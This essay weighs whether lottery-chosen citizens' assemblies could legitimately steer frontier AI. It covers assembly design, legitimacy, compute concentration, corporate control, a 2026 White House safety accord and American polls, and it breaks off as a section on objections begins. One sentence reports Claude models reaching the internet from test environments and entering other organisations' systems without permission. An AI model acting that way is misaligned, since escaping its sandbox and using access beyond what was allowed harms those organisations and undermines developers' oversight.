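# Whether citizens' assemblies can legitimately steer the development of frontier AI

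## What a citizens' assembly is and what makes its decisions legitimate

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to learn about a public question, discuss it and agree on recommendations. Governments have put questions about abortion, voting systems, city budgets and climate policy to assemblies or to smaller bodies with the same design. According to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*, public authorities in 28 member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, held 716 of these exercises between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 members in all. Most serve a locality or a region, as did 103 of the 148 that the OECD recorded between 2021 and 2023.

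Some political theorists now want assemblies to deliberate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Whether an assembly could legitimately steer the development of these models is disputed.

The argument in favour starts from the fact that the few companies that train frontier models make choices that affect nearly everyone, and almost nobody outside them has a say. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, concluded in her August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that more people must take part before anyone makes the consequential decisions. A month later, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, she went further and proposed that an assembly independent of both developers and national governments could slow the technology down.

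The argument against assemblies starts with their lack of speed and expertise. In the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026), who admires assemblies, gives the example of a technical incident. Diagnosing one takes speed and specialised knowledge, and sharing the details with an assembly might be dangerous. Landemore concedes part of this. She would prefer in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly, but thinks there may not be time. A critic can therefore accept everything she writes about concentration and still expect developers to settle the matter before the public answers.

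### The five phases

The stages of an assembly are recruitment, learning, deliberation, decision and follow-up. Before these begin, a commissioning body, usually a government, sets the remit, which is the question for the members and the limits on their answer. DemocracyNext's *Before the Assembly*, a guide from a non-profit that promotes assemblies, allows at least two months to design the process and secure a commitment from the authorities.

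Recruitment can take another two months. Organisers typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations at random, then hold a second lottery among the people who accept, adjusted so that the final group resembles the population.

In the learning phase, members read briefings and question experts, campaigners and people with a stake in the outcome. They then deliberate, weighing reasons and evidence, and may change their minds. Trained facilitators move them between small-group discussions and full sessions, so that people who would not speak in front of a hundred strangers can still contribute.

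The members then draft recommendations and vote on them, most often by simple majority, and a minority report may record any dissent. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a recent assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. They considered more than 50 proposals and approved 35.

In the follow-up stage, the commissioning body receives the report, says which recommendations it accepts and explains why it rejects the rest. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied 289 processes for the OECD, could trace what happened next in only 55. In 76% of those, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they had carried out none. The record across all 289 is probably worse, because authorities have more reason to publicise acting on a report than shelving it.

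Figures for the size and length of citizens' assemblies come from few cases. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, found six full-scale assemblies in the OECD's data up to 2020. They averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over 47 weeks. DemocracyNext gives similar figures for national assemblies, with 15 to 25 days and, in Ireland and France, 100 to 185 members. With four months of preparation, an assembly of average length takes about fifteen months from the first conversation to the final report.

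The cost of a citizens' assembly varies widely. DemocracyNext's examples range from $47,500 for a small local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the British range at £150,000 to £750,000. An assembly in Petaluma, California, that met over five weekends cost $450,000, according to New America's *Dollars for Democracy*. Much of the money goes to paying members for their time and hiring facilitators.

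### Juries, polls and consultations

A mini-public is any small group of citizens chosen by lottery to deliberate. The table compares the main types with two more familiar ways of consulting the public, and includes Česnulaitytė's averages for the mini-publics.

| Form | Who takes part | Time spent meeting | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | About 90 people, by lottery | 19 days over 11 months | Detailed joint recommendations |
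| Citizens' jury or panel | About 34 people, by lottery | 4 days over 5 weeks | Joint recommendations |
| Consensus conference | About 16 people, by lottery | 4 days over 2 weeks | Joint recommendations, often on new technology |
| Deliberative poll | About 226 people, by lottery | Under 2 days | Individual opinions, and how they changed |
| Opinion poll | A sample of the public | None | Individual opinions as they stand |
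| Open consultation | Anyone who responds | Varies | Separate submissions |

Organisers use the label "citizens' assembly" inconsistently. Česnulaitytė grouped processes by design rather than by name, and so counted five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries. Snohomish County's assembly, with 40 members and three weekends of meetings, was also closer to a jury. Readers who hear that an assembly has taken a position on AI may want to check how many days it met.

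A deliberative poll shows what people think once they have had time to learn and talk, but participants don't have to agree on anything, so they never have to turn their opinions into a workable rule. An ordinary opinion poll leaves out the learning as well. The problem with open consultations is that participants select themselves. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite research showing that these participants are disproportionately older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, and add that groups with the most to lose tend to dominate. In a consultation on frontier AI, those groups would include developers.

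AI-mediated consultation, in which AI models question many people and summarise or combine their answers, is closer to a poll than to an assembly because each participant talks to a model and not to the other participants. Landemore wants to begin with such a consultation but treats its result as an interim draft for people to correct by deliberating together.

### Two senses of legitimacy

A power to decide is legitimate in the normative sense if it is rightful, and in the sociological sense if the public believes it is rightful. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the sociological sense, which researchers can study without first settling what makes power rightful.

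A decision can have normative legitimacy without sociological legitimacy, or the reverse. If a court acquits an unpopular defendant after a fair trial, but the whole town believes that somebody bribed the judge, the verdict is legitimate only in the normative sense. Landemore recalls that men wrote most early democratic constitutions, for men. Such a constitution could have sociological legitimacy for generations because people generally accepted it, even though women, half of the adults it governed, had no part in writing it. Assemblies can fail in either way. The public may distrust an assembly that was fair and careful, or accept one that heard only from experts picked by an interested party.

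Legitimacy in either sense is different from good performance. Abiri gives the example of social media platforms, which let far more people publish and organise, but whose users still asked what right a handful of firms had to set the rules for speech. He applies the point to AI in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), which discusses the long "constitution" in which the developer Anthropic sets out the values it intends for its model Claude. Abiri admires the document and its openness, but denies that publishing it gave the company democratic authority. His distinction also counts against assemblies, because making wise recommendations does not give an assembly the right to impose them.

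Surveys suggest that the idea of assemblies is popular. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* reports a 2020 Pew survey in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, where an average of 77% thought it important for governments to create them. In a 2021 Sciences Po survey of France, Germany, Italy and Britain, majorities of 55% to 71% wanted governments to be obliged to carry out assemblies' recommendations. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė cite other studies in which citizens preferred assemblies to be advisory, so public support for binding powers is uncertain. The political scientist Yanina Welp (2026), in *Why citizens' assemblies can't tackle populism*, denies that mini-publics are a means of restoring trust. General approval of assemblies is also weak evidence of their legitimacy. Stronger evidence would be that people who disliked a particular recommendation still accepted the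 assembly's right to make it.

### From advice to veto

Nearly all citizens' assemblies are advisory. The commissioning body may promise to consider the recommendations, or the law may require it to respond, but it can still reject them.

Some citizens' bodies can set an agenda by choosing what others must consider. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a standing council of 24 citizens picks topics and convenes separate citizens' panels to deliberate on them. Flanigan and Volić (2026), in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*, call it the first permanent citizens' council with this power. The panels produce recommendations, not laws. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy*, an OECD overview, includes a related approach in which legislation requires a deliberative process before the law on a given issue can change, though lawmakers need not follow what the citizens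 recommend.

A body has the power to decide if its conclusions take effect without anyone else's approval, as a trial jury's verdict does. Modern citizens' assemblies very rarely have that power. A veto is narrower, since its holder can block a proposal but cannot choose what happens instead. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical "consent assemblies" that would judge on the public's behalf whether companies may collect personal data or reuse it to train generative AI. The members could set conditions or refuse consent. Nobody has yet convened such an assembly.

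An assembly steers AI development if its conclusions change what developers do and nobody can ignore them without consequences. The power to make decisions clearly meets this definition. The power to veto does too, although it can only block things, so an assembly could stop a training run but could not direct money to safety research. The power to set an agenda is a weaker form of steering, but it can force a legislature to consider a question that developers would rather avoid.

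An assembly's advice steers a decision only when someone with power has committed beforehand to act on it, or when rejecting it would be politically damaging. Ireland's assembly on abortion only made recommendations, but the government then called a referendum, and in 2018 voters changed the constitution. If a developer can quietly ignore an assembly's report, the process is consultation, however well the assembly deliberated.

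### Four tests

**Who authorised the body?** Authorisation is the act or procedure by which people give a body the right to decide for them. Choosing members by lottery does not confer that right. The members may match the population in age, income and schooling, but nobody has thereby agreed to obey them. The right has to come from another source, such as a statute, a vote in parliament or a referendum. A company can also commission an assembly, but it can hand over only the control it already has over its own products. Abiri asks whether the company should have had that control in the first place, and commissioning an assembly does not settle that question. Assemblies with more power need stronger authorisation. An advisory assembly can rely on the authority of whoever acts on its advice, while one that decides or vetoes needs authority of its own.

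**Who is included?** This depends on which population the members should resemble and how well they resemble it. For a town plan, the population is the town's residents. A frontier model has users in dozens of countries and affects people who have never used it, so the boundary is contested. Flanigan and Volić note that volunteers tend to be older and more educated than the public, which is why organisers impose quotas. But quotas correct only for the traits organisers think to measure. If mostly enthusiasts accept an invitation to discuss AI, the group can match the census and still overrepresent enthusiasm for AI.

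To reach an informed and independent judgement, members need time, balanced evidence and protection from pressure. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days of meetings, public disclosure of who funds the assembly, and an operator separate from the commissioning body. Members should also be able to call their own witnesses, because whoever picks the experts can influence the assembly's conclusions. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that experts addressed members in 79% of processes, but members had the right to request information or speakers in only 35%. Kyi and colleagues cite research finding that elites had difficulty manipulating mini-publics through framing. But members who resist framing can still lack facts that nobody has told them, and developers hold much of the evidence about frontier models.

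Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to the people affected, who can impose consequences. Assembly members disband afterwards, and voters cannot remove them. This frees them to judge a question on its merits, but they also face no consequences for judging badly. That matters less when the assembly only advises, because officials choose what to adopt, give their reasons and face the next election. If the assembly itself decides, that accountability is lost unless something replaces it, such as a later review or a power to reverse the decision. If a company commissions the assembly, the company's directors answer mainly to shareholders, and most of the people affected are not shareholders.

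Snohomish County's assembly does well on most of these tests. The county government asked how it should conduct its own business, drew members by lottery from the residents it serves, and remains answerable to them at elections. The assembly's weak point is time. Members worked a little over 1,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours each, while DemocracyNext's rule of thumb is 40 hours. If the county had asked the same 40 people whether a developer should train a more powerful model, it could not have given them any authority over the developer, and they would have represented only a small fraction of the people affected.

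## Finding out who decides about frontier AI now

Executives at about five American companies make most of the decisions about frontier AI. They choose what to train, how the models should behave and when to release them. An assembly that hopes to steer the technology has to influence these people or someone who can overrule them.

The number five comes from *AI Chip Users* (2026) by Epoch AI, an institute that measures trends in AI. Epoch's researchers believe that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI had more compute (chips and computing time) than any other developers in 2025 and 2026. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now belongs to SpaceX. The count leaves out the leading Chinese developers, some of which compete with far fewer chips. Adding the six leading Chinese AI firms mentioned in Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* would bring the number to eleven.

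### Compute, chips and countries

Outsiders can measure compute better than any other part of this concentration. Chips differ in power, so Epoch AI converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. It divides a chip's peak number of operations by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as powerful as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The table gives the estimates from Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

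| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Developers rarely disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers infer most of these figures from power capacity and spending. OpenAI is the only one of the five to have published its power capacity over several years. That capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because the chips also improved, OpenAI's computing power grew even more, about 17-fold.

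The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million AI chips were then running worldwide, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation. On that basis, the five developers used a little under 40% of the total. If it takes six months instead, the world total falls to about 12 million and their share rises to roughly half. Much of the rest probably goes to smaller developers, the systems that choose posts and adverts on social media, and models for images, biology and robotics.

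The leading developers' share of the world's computing power may grow quickly. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's total tripled. As Epoch AI illustrates, if two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power and theirs grew a third faster than the world's total, they would have about 80% within five years. This calculation is not a forecast, since chip factories may be unable to keep up.

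Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Their combined share was 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's calculation from the same data. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Anthropic has also agreed to rent an entire data centre from SpaceX. Two of Anthropic's suppliers are also its competitors. A supplier could disrupt a developer's training plans by declining to renew a contract.

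The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of AI compute, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). New factories take years to build. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute.

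Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, and about 18% elsewhere. Chinese companies own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and any computing time they rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. China's own industry can't yet make up the shortfall, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

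### Few builders, many users

Far more people use frontier AI than build it. According to company figures collected by Landemore, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, Google's Gemini has more than 900 million, and Meta AI has about a billion. These totals can't be added together because many people use more than one of the products, but on any reasonable guess about the overlap, well over a billion people use at least one.

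The compute figures include both the computing used to develop models and the computing used to run them. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to running models for its users. A developer with a large share of the world's chips may therefore just have a popular product. Popularity gives users some influence as customers, because they can complain, cancel a subscription or move to a competitor. But they have this influence only after a developer has trained and released a model, and people who don't use AI don't have it at all.

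Open-weight models make it even harder to tell who decides. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. Chinese firms make many of the best open-weight models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the most capable open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese firm Z.ai.

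Companies and individuals have widely adopted these models, and Epoch AI suggests that demand may be surging. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, but revenue understates their reach because people can often run an open-weight model without paying its maker.

A four-month gap weakens American developers' control over what the public can do with AI. If one of them withholds a capability because it seems dangerous, a similar one may be freely available before the end of the year, and nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Open weights do less to spread control over the frontier itself. Small groups of executives also decide to train Chinese models, and people who adapt those models have no more say in the training than ChatGPT users have in OpenAI's.

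### Who controls the developers

Whoever can replace a company's chief executive has the final say within it. At the end of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, also through ten-vote shares. Musk controls SpaceX. Other shareholders in these three companies can't outvote the founders.

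OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual arrangements. A non-profit foundation appoints the board of OpenAI's commercial arm. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Both arrangements are meant to put a public mission ahead of profit, but the public doesn't choose the foundation's directors or the trustees.

Formal control can also fail when staff resist it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but took him back within five days, after nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Skilled researchers are scarce, so their threat to leave carries more weight than a petition from users. These researchers are also concentrated in a few places. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Meta and Alphabet in nearby Silicon Valley, and DeepMind in London.

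### The Accord, the task force and SAFA

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies agreed on some new checks by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six executives, all of them men: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which own much of the world's compute, are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company.

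Under the two-page accord, a company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. An external auditor should assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

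The accord is voluntary and creates no legal requirements, but it leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The companies set dates for these measures at a meeting with the government on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each of the six has until 31 December to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The commitment on boards is looser. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

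Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Their independence is also open to doubt, because each company hires its own auditor and the reports go to the company's board. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they work under laws that let regulators punish them for going easy on a client. AI auditors face no equivalent oversight under the accord.

The government was represented at the meeting by its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of the vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that Ferguson's agency is investigating several of the companies whose relations with the government he now helps to manage. The task force therefore has more leverage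 than a voluntary accord would suggest, but officials can use that leverage however the administration prefers.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own standards body, which OpenAI confirmed in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hope to launch it by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers are still undefined.

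The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the negotiations by 李, attributes the plan's failure to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would get further involved. Meta and many developers of open-weight models will probably be outside the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry worry that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors.

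Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and that SAFA would have no such overseer. Self-regulation can draw on expertise that a government lacks, but the objection is a good one because companies without an overseer can weaken a standard when it becomes expensive.

The public has no direct part in the accord, the task force or the plans for SAFA. Americans can vote for a different president or Congress, but people elsewhere can't. Polls suggest that the public would have chosen differently. Austin cites one in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, and another in which 63% favoured a pause in development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Neither poll involved deliberation, so the figures are better evidence of unease than of support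 for a particular policy.

### Who makes each decision

The table shows how these arrangements apply to the five main decisions. Details differ between companies. The middle column describes common practice, since developers are mostly free to choose their own advisers.

| Decision | Who decides | Whom they consult | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to train | The developer's executives | Senior researchers, investors and suppliers of compute | The board or controlling shareholders; suppliers can limit the compute |
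| How a model should behave | A small internal team, with executives' approval | A few outside experts | The board; legislators and courts, on particular harms |
| How to use a model internally | Executives and research managers | The internal safety team | The board, with advice from the auditor |
| Whether to release a model | Executives | Safety staff and, for some models, government testers | The board; regulators, where a law applies |
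| Whether to pause | Executives | The board and sometimes other developers | The board or controlling shareholders; the federal government may punish a pause |

The last column lists governments mainly as limits on particular acts. Some American states and the European Union impose duties on developers, but in the United States no public body has to approve a training run before it starts. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models, but 李 reports that members of SAFA's working group doubt the center has enough resources for the job.

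Few people make the decisions about how a model behaves, though these decisions directly affect the largest number of people. Tens of millions of people talk to Claude, and Landemore notes that a small team at Anthropic wrote the 2026 version of Claude's constitution, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. Outsiders can at least compare the published text with what the model does.

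Internal use is much harder for outsiders to follow. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research before the public knows the model exists, and this kind of work is growing fast. The value of the coding agents OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI. Internal tests can also affect organisations that had no say in them. Mascellino describes four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from Anthropic's test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

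Pausing is the only decision on which the federal government has openly taken a side. Shortly before the accord, Trump threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Developers can slow down alone, as OpenAI and Anthropic each did with some of their training in 2026, but doing so together is riskier because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The companies have called that law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. Austin reads the accord's approval of regular meetings as a soft waiver of the law, which the administration could withdraw from any agreement it disliked. Even if an assembly persuaded every American developer to pause, it might still need the White House to agree.

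## Judging whether concentration is a reason for an assembly

A few executives make the main decisions about frontier AI, but it doesn't follow that an assembly should make them instead. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, and hardly anyone proposes putting their designs to a panel of citizens. Governments certify the aircraft and investigate crashes. Supporters of an assembly have to explain what is wrong with so few people deciding, and why an assembly chosen by lottery would fix it. They give three answers: nobody authorised the developers' power, a small and similar group overlooks too much, and people chosen by lottery are harder to influence.

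### Power that nobody authorised

The argument from missing authorisation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers set rules that shape what more than a billion people can find out, say and do.
2. Such rules are legitimate only if they come from institutions that people recognise as speaking for them.
3. A developer's executives and board are not an institution of that kind.
4. A citizens' assembly is.
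5. So an assembly should set the rules, or at least help to set them.

Abiri supports everything here except the claim about assemblies. In his view, developers hold "de facto public authority without the ordinary pathways of public authorization". His evidence comes mostly from social media, where companies tried to earn acceptance by imitating public institutions, writing rules in legal language and letting users appeal. Meta went furthest by setting up its Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri grants that these procedures can make moderation less arbitrary, but they don't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A developer that adds an appeals process to its chatbot would still have to justify its own power.

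Abiri would move the rules into statutes, agency regulations or industry codes that a regulator supervises, because people already expect law to come from these sources. He treats mini-publics as one useful tool within that system, provided the members are credibly representative, the proceedings are public, and the institution receiving the recommendations must either adopt them or justify departing from them. An assembly on its own starts with much less recognition than a parliament. In Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, drawing on the theorist Hanna Pitkin, compares a representative sample to a map of the public, which can inform decisions but has no authority to make them.

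Another difficulty is that Abiri judges legitimacy by public acceptance. He cites survey research in China in which respondents considered even online censorship more legitimate when it had a legal form, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. If orderly procedures alone can win acceptance, a developer might satisfy the public without giving up any power. Abiri recognizes this danger, which he calls legitimacy-washing.

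Supporters can avoid the difficulty by arguing that people are owed a say over power that shapes their lives, whether or not they complain. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) takes this view of automated systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Such private power needs justifying much as state power does, but the right way to justify it depends on the kind of power and the drawbacks of each method. This is a reason to do something about unauthorised power, but an assembly may not be the right response.

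### What a similar group overlooks

Another argument concerns the quality of decisions:

1. A small group of people with similar training and interests decides how to develop frontier AI.
2. On hard problems, such a group gets stuck where a more varied group would not.
3. A lottery produces a more varied group.
4. So a group chosen by lottery should take part in the decisions.

Landemore made the general case in *Democratic Reason* (2013), a decade before she applied it to AI. She relied on Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability".

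A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose there are four possible safety plans, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points. An engineer can turn either of the two weakest plans into the 3-point plan, but can't improve it further. A nurse can't improve the two weakest plans, but can turn the 3-point plan into the 4-point plan. Starting from a plan picked at random, the engineer reaches 3.25 points on average and the nurse 2.75, so the engineer is the better problem-solver. Ten engineers who think alike still average 3.25, because none of them can improve the 3-point plan. A team with at least one engineer and one nurse always reaches 4.

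If a large crowd is half engineers and half nurses, picking the ten best individuals gives ten engineers, while picking ten people at random gives a mixed team about 499 times out of 500. The random team therefore nearly always beats the team of the best individuals. Hong and Page proved a general version of this for problems that no individual can always solve, provided that for every plan short of the best, somebody in the population can improve it.

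In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the theorem was false as stated, because Hong and Page had left out a necessary assumption, and that it became trivial once she repaired it. The random team wins because the assumptions guarantee that a large enough one contains everybody it needs, while the "best" team, unlike a team of real experts, consists of copies of one person. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which random teams did slightly better than the best individuals, but Grim and colleagues (2019) found that teams of the best performers could win when the problems were less random, so that skill at one part carried over to the next.

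Another reason the theorem fits AI governance badly is that it assumes everyone agrees on how many points each plan is worth and recognises an improvement when they see one. People who disagree about whether to slow AI down often disagree about what would count as an improvement. A varied group may usefully bring that disagreement into the open, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the group to resolve it.

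The more modest claim that people with different experience notice different things still holds. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han describe David Robinson's study of the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys to transplant patients in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about how much weight to give to factors such as age and medical history. They then had to share the debate with patients and donor families, who understood the problem differently. It took a decade, but the groups reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

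This case is better evidence than the theorem because it concerns a real algorithm and a real conflict of values. But the patients and families took part because they had an interest in the outcome, not because they were chosen by lot. The case supports listening to a wider range of people, which a developer could do by hiring differently or consulting patients, teachers and translators, while still making every decision itself.

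### People who are hard to lobby

The last argument is about independence:

1. Wealthy companies can influence people who hold office for a long time, or who need money and votes to keep it.
2. People chosen by lottery don't know in advance that they will serve, and can't run for re-election.
3. Few of them have a larger stake in the companies than the public has.
4. So they are more likely than executives or politicians to judge the companies in the public's interest.
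5. So they should have some power over what the companies do.

The political theorist Aytac develops this argument most fully in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*. He proposes "citizen boards of governance" for the largest social media platforms and search engines. Each company would have its own board of 51 people, chosen by lottery for three-year terms. The board could freeze or veto an algorithm that ranks or recommends content, and could commission a new one from a university or the company's own staff. Aytac confines the proposal to these algorithms, partly because a single topic is easier for non-specialists to master, so applying it to frontier AI goes beyond his argument.

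Selection by lottery does make it hard for a developer to plant a friendly member. If a developer employs 10,000 of America's roughly 260 million adults, the chance that a purely random group of 100 includes any of its employees is about 1 in 260. Many members would use the company's products, and some would own its shares through a pension fund, but the same is true of many people outside the group. Independence depends on the members' interests roughly matching the public's.

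The protection is weaker once the members' names are known. A lobbyist who couldn't predict which 51 people would serve has three years to get to know them. Aytac would replace a third of each board every year, so that newcomers could learn from longer-serving members and not only from experts. Each of the country's ten largest parties would appoint one adviser to help the board. Members could also call hearings in which rival experts challenge each other's claims. An assembly that meets for 19 days gives lobbyists less time to influence members, who also have less time to learn to tell when somebody is misleading them.

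Independence is the strongest reason for using a lottery, because elected politicians lack it. But independence, like wisdom, doesn't give the assembly's members a right to decide.

### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls suggest that the public isn't content with what developers are doing, and all three arguments would matter less if it were. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national surveys from 2026, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

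| Pollster and dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace in the US? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace of, or speed up research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, keep pace 37%, speed up 7% |
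| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, keep pace 14%, move faster 5% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
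| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |

The direction is the same in every poll. Four of the polls published results by party, and Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all four. In three of them, majorities of Republicans also chose "too fast" or "too quickly". In the fourth, by CBS, 41% of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down.

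The size of the majority is much less certain. Quinnipiac found 77% in favour of stopping or slowing down, while CBS had found 55% about a week earlier. Sampling error can't easily explain a gap of 22 points, but the wording might. Quinnipiac asked about stopping or slowing down so that safety could be evaluated, and gave no reason to continue, such as competition with China. Fox asked about the use of AI, and a parent might dislike its use in schools without having an opinion on how fast companies should train new models.

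Support for regulation also looks high. The poll that Austin cites, in which 86% of Americans favoured independent safety standards, is more informative than most because its question included a drawback, slower development. But respondents didn't have to say how much slower development should be, or who should write the standards.

Politicians can reasonably act on widespread unease even when the public hasn't deliberated, just as voters don't have to pass an exam before an election. But poll answers can't be turned into a rule. One person who wants companies to "slow down" may mean for a month, and another for ten years. Some might change their minds after hearing President Trump's argument that America would lose its lead over China if it slowed down. Others might want to stop altogether after hearing the results of safety tests. An assembly or a deliberative poll could present both the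 argument and the test results to participants and record whether their views changed.

The polls also complicate the case for an assembly. None of the five pollsters asked who should decide, and if majorities already want a slower pace, politicians hardly need an assembly to discover it. Elections are supposed to take up such issues, and Hendrix notes that the Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to AI regulation in the midterm campaign. An assembly would add something only if its recommendations were more precise than poll results or harder to ignore.

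### Himmelreich's five objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) opposes the idea that more people should be more involved in more decisions about AI. His argument is not specifically about assemblies, but each of his five objections applies to them in some form. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) reply most directly, in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, but address only four of the five.

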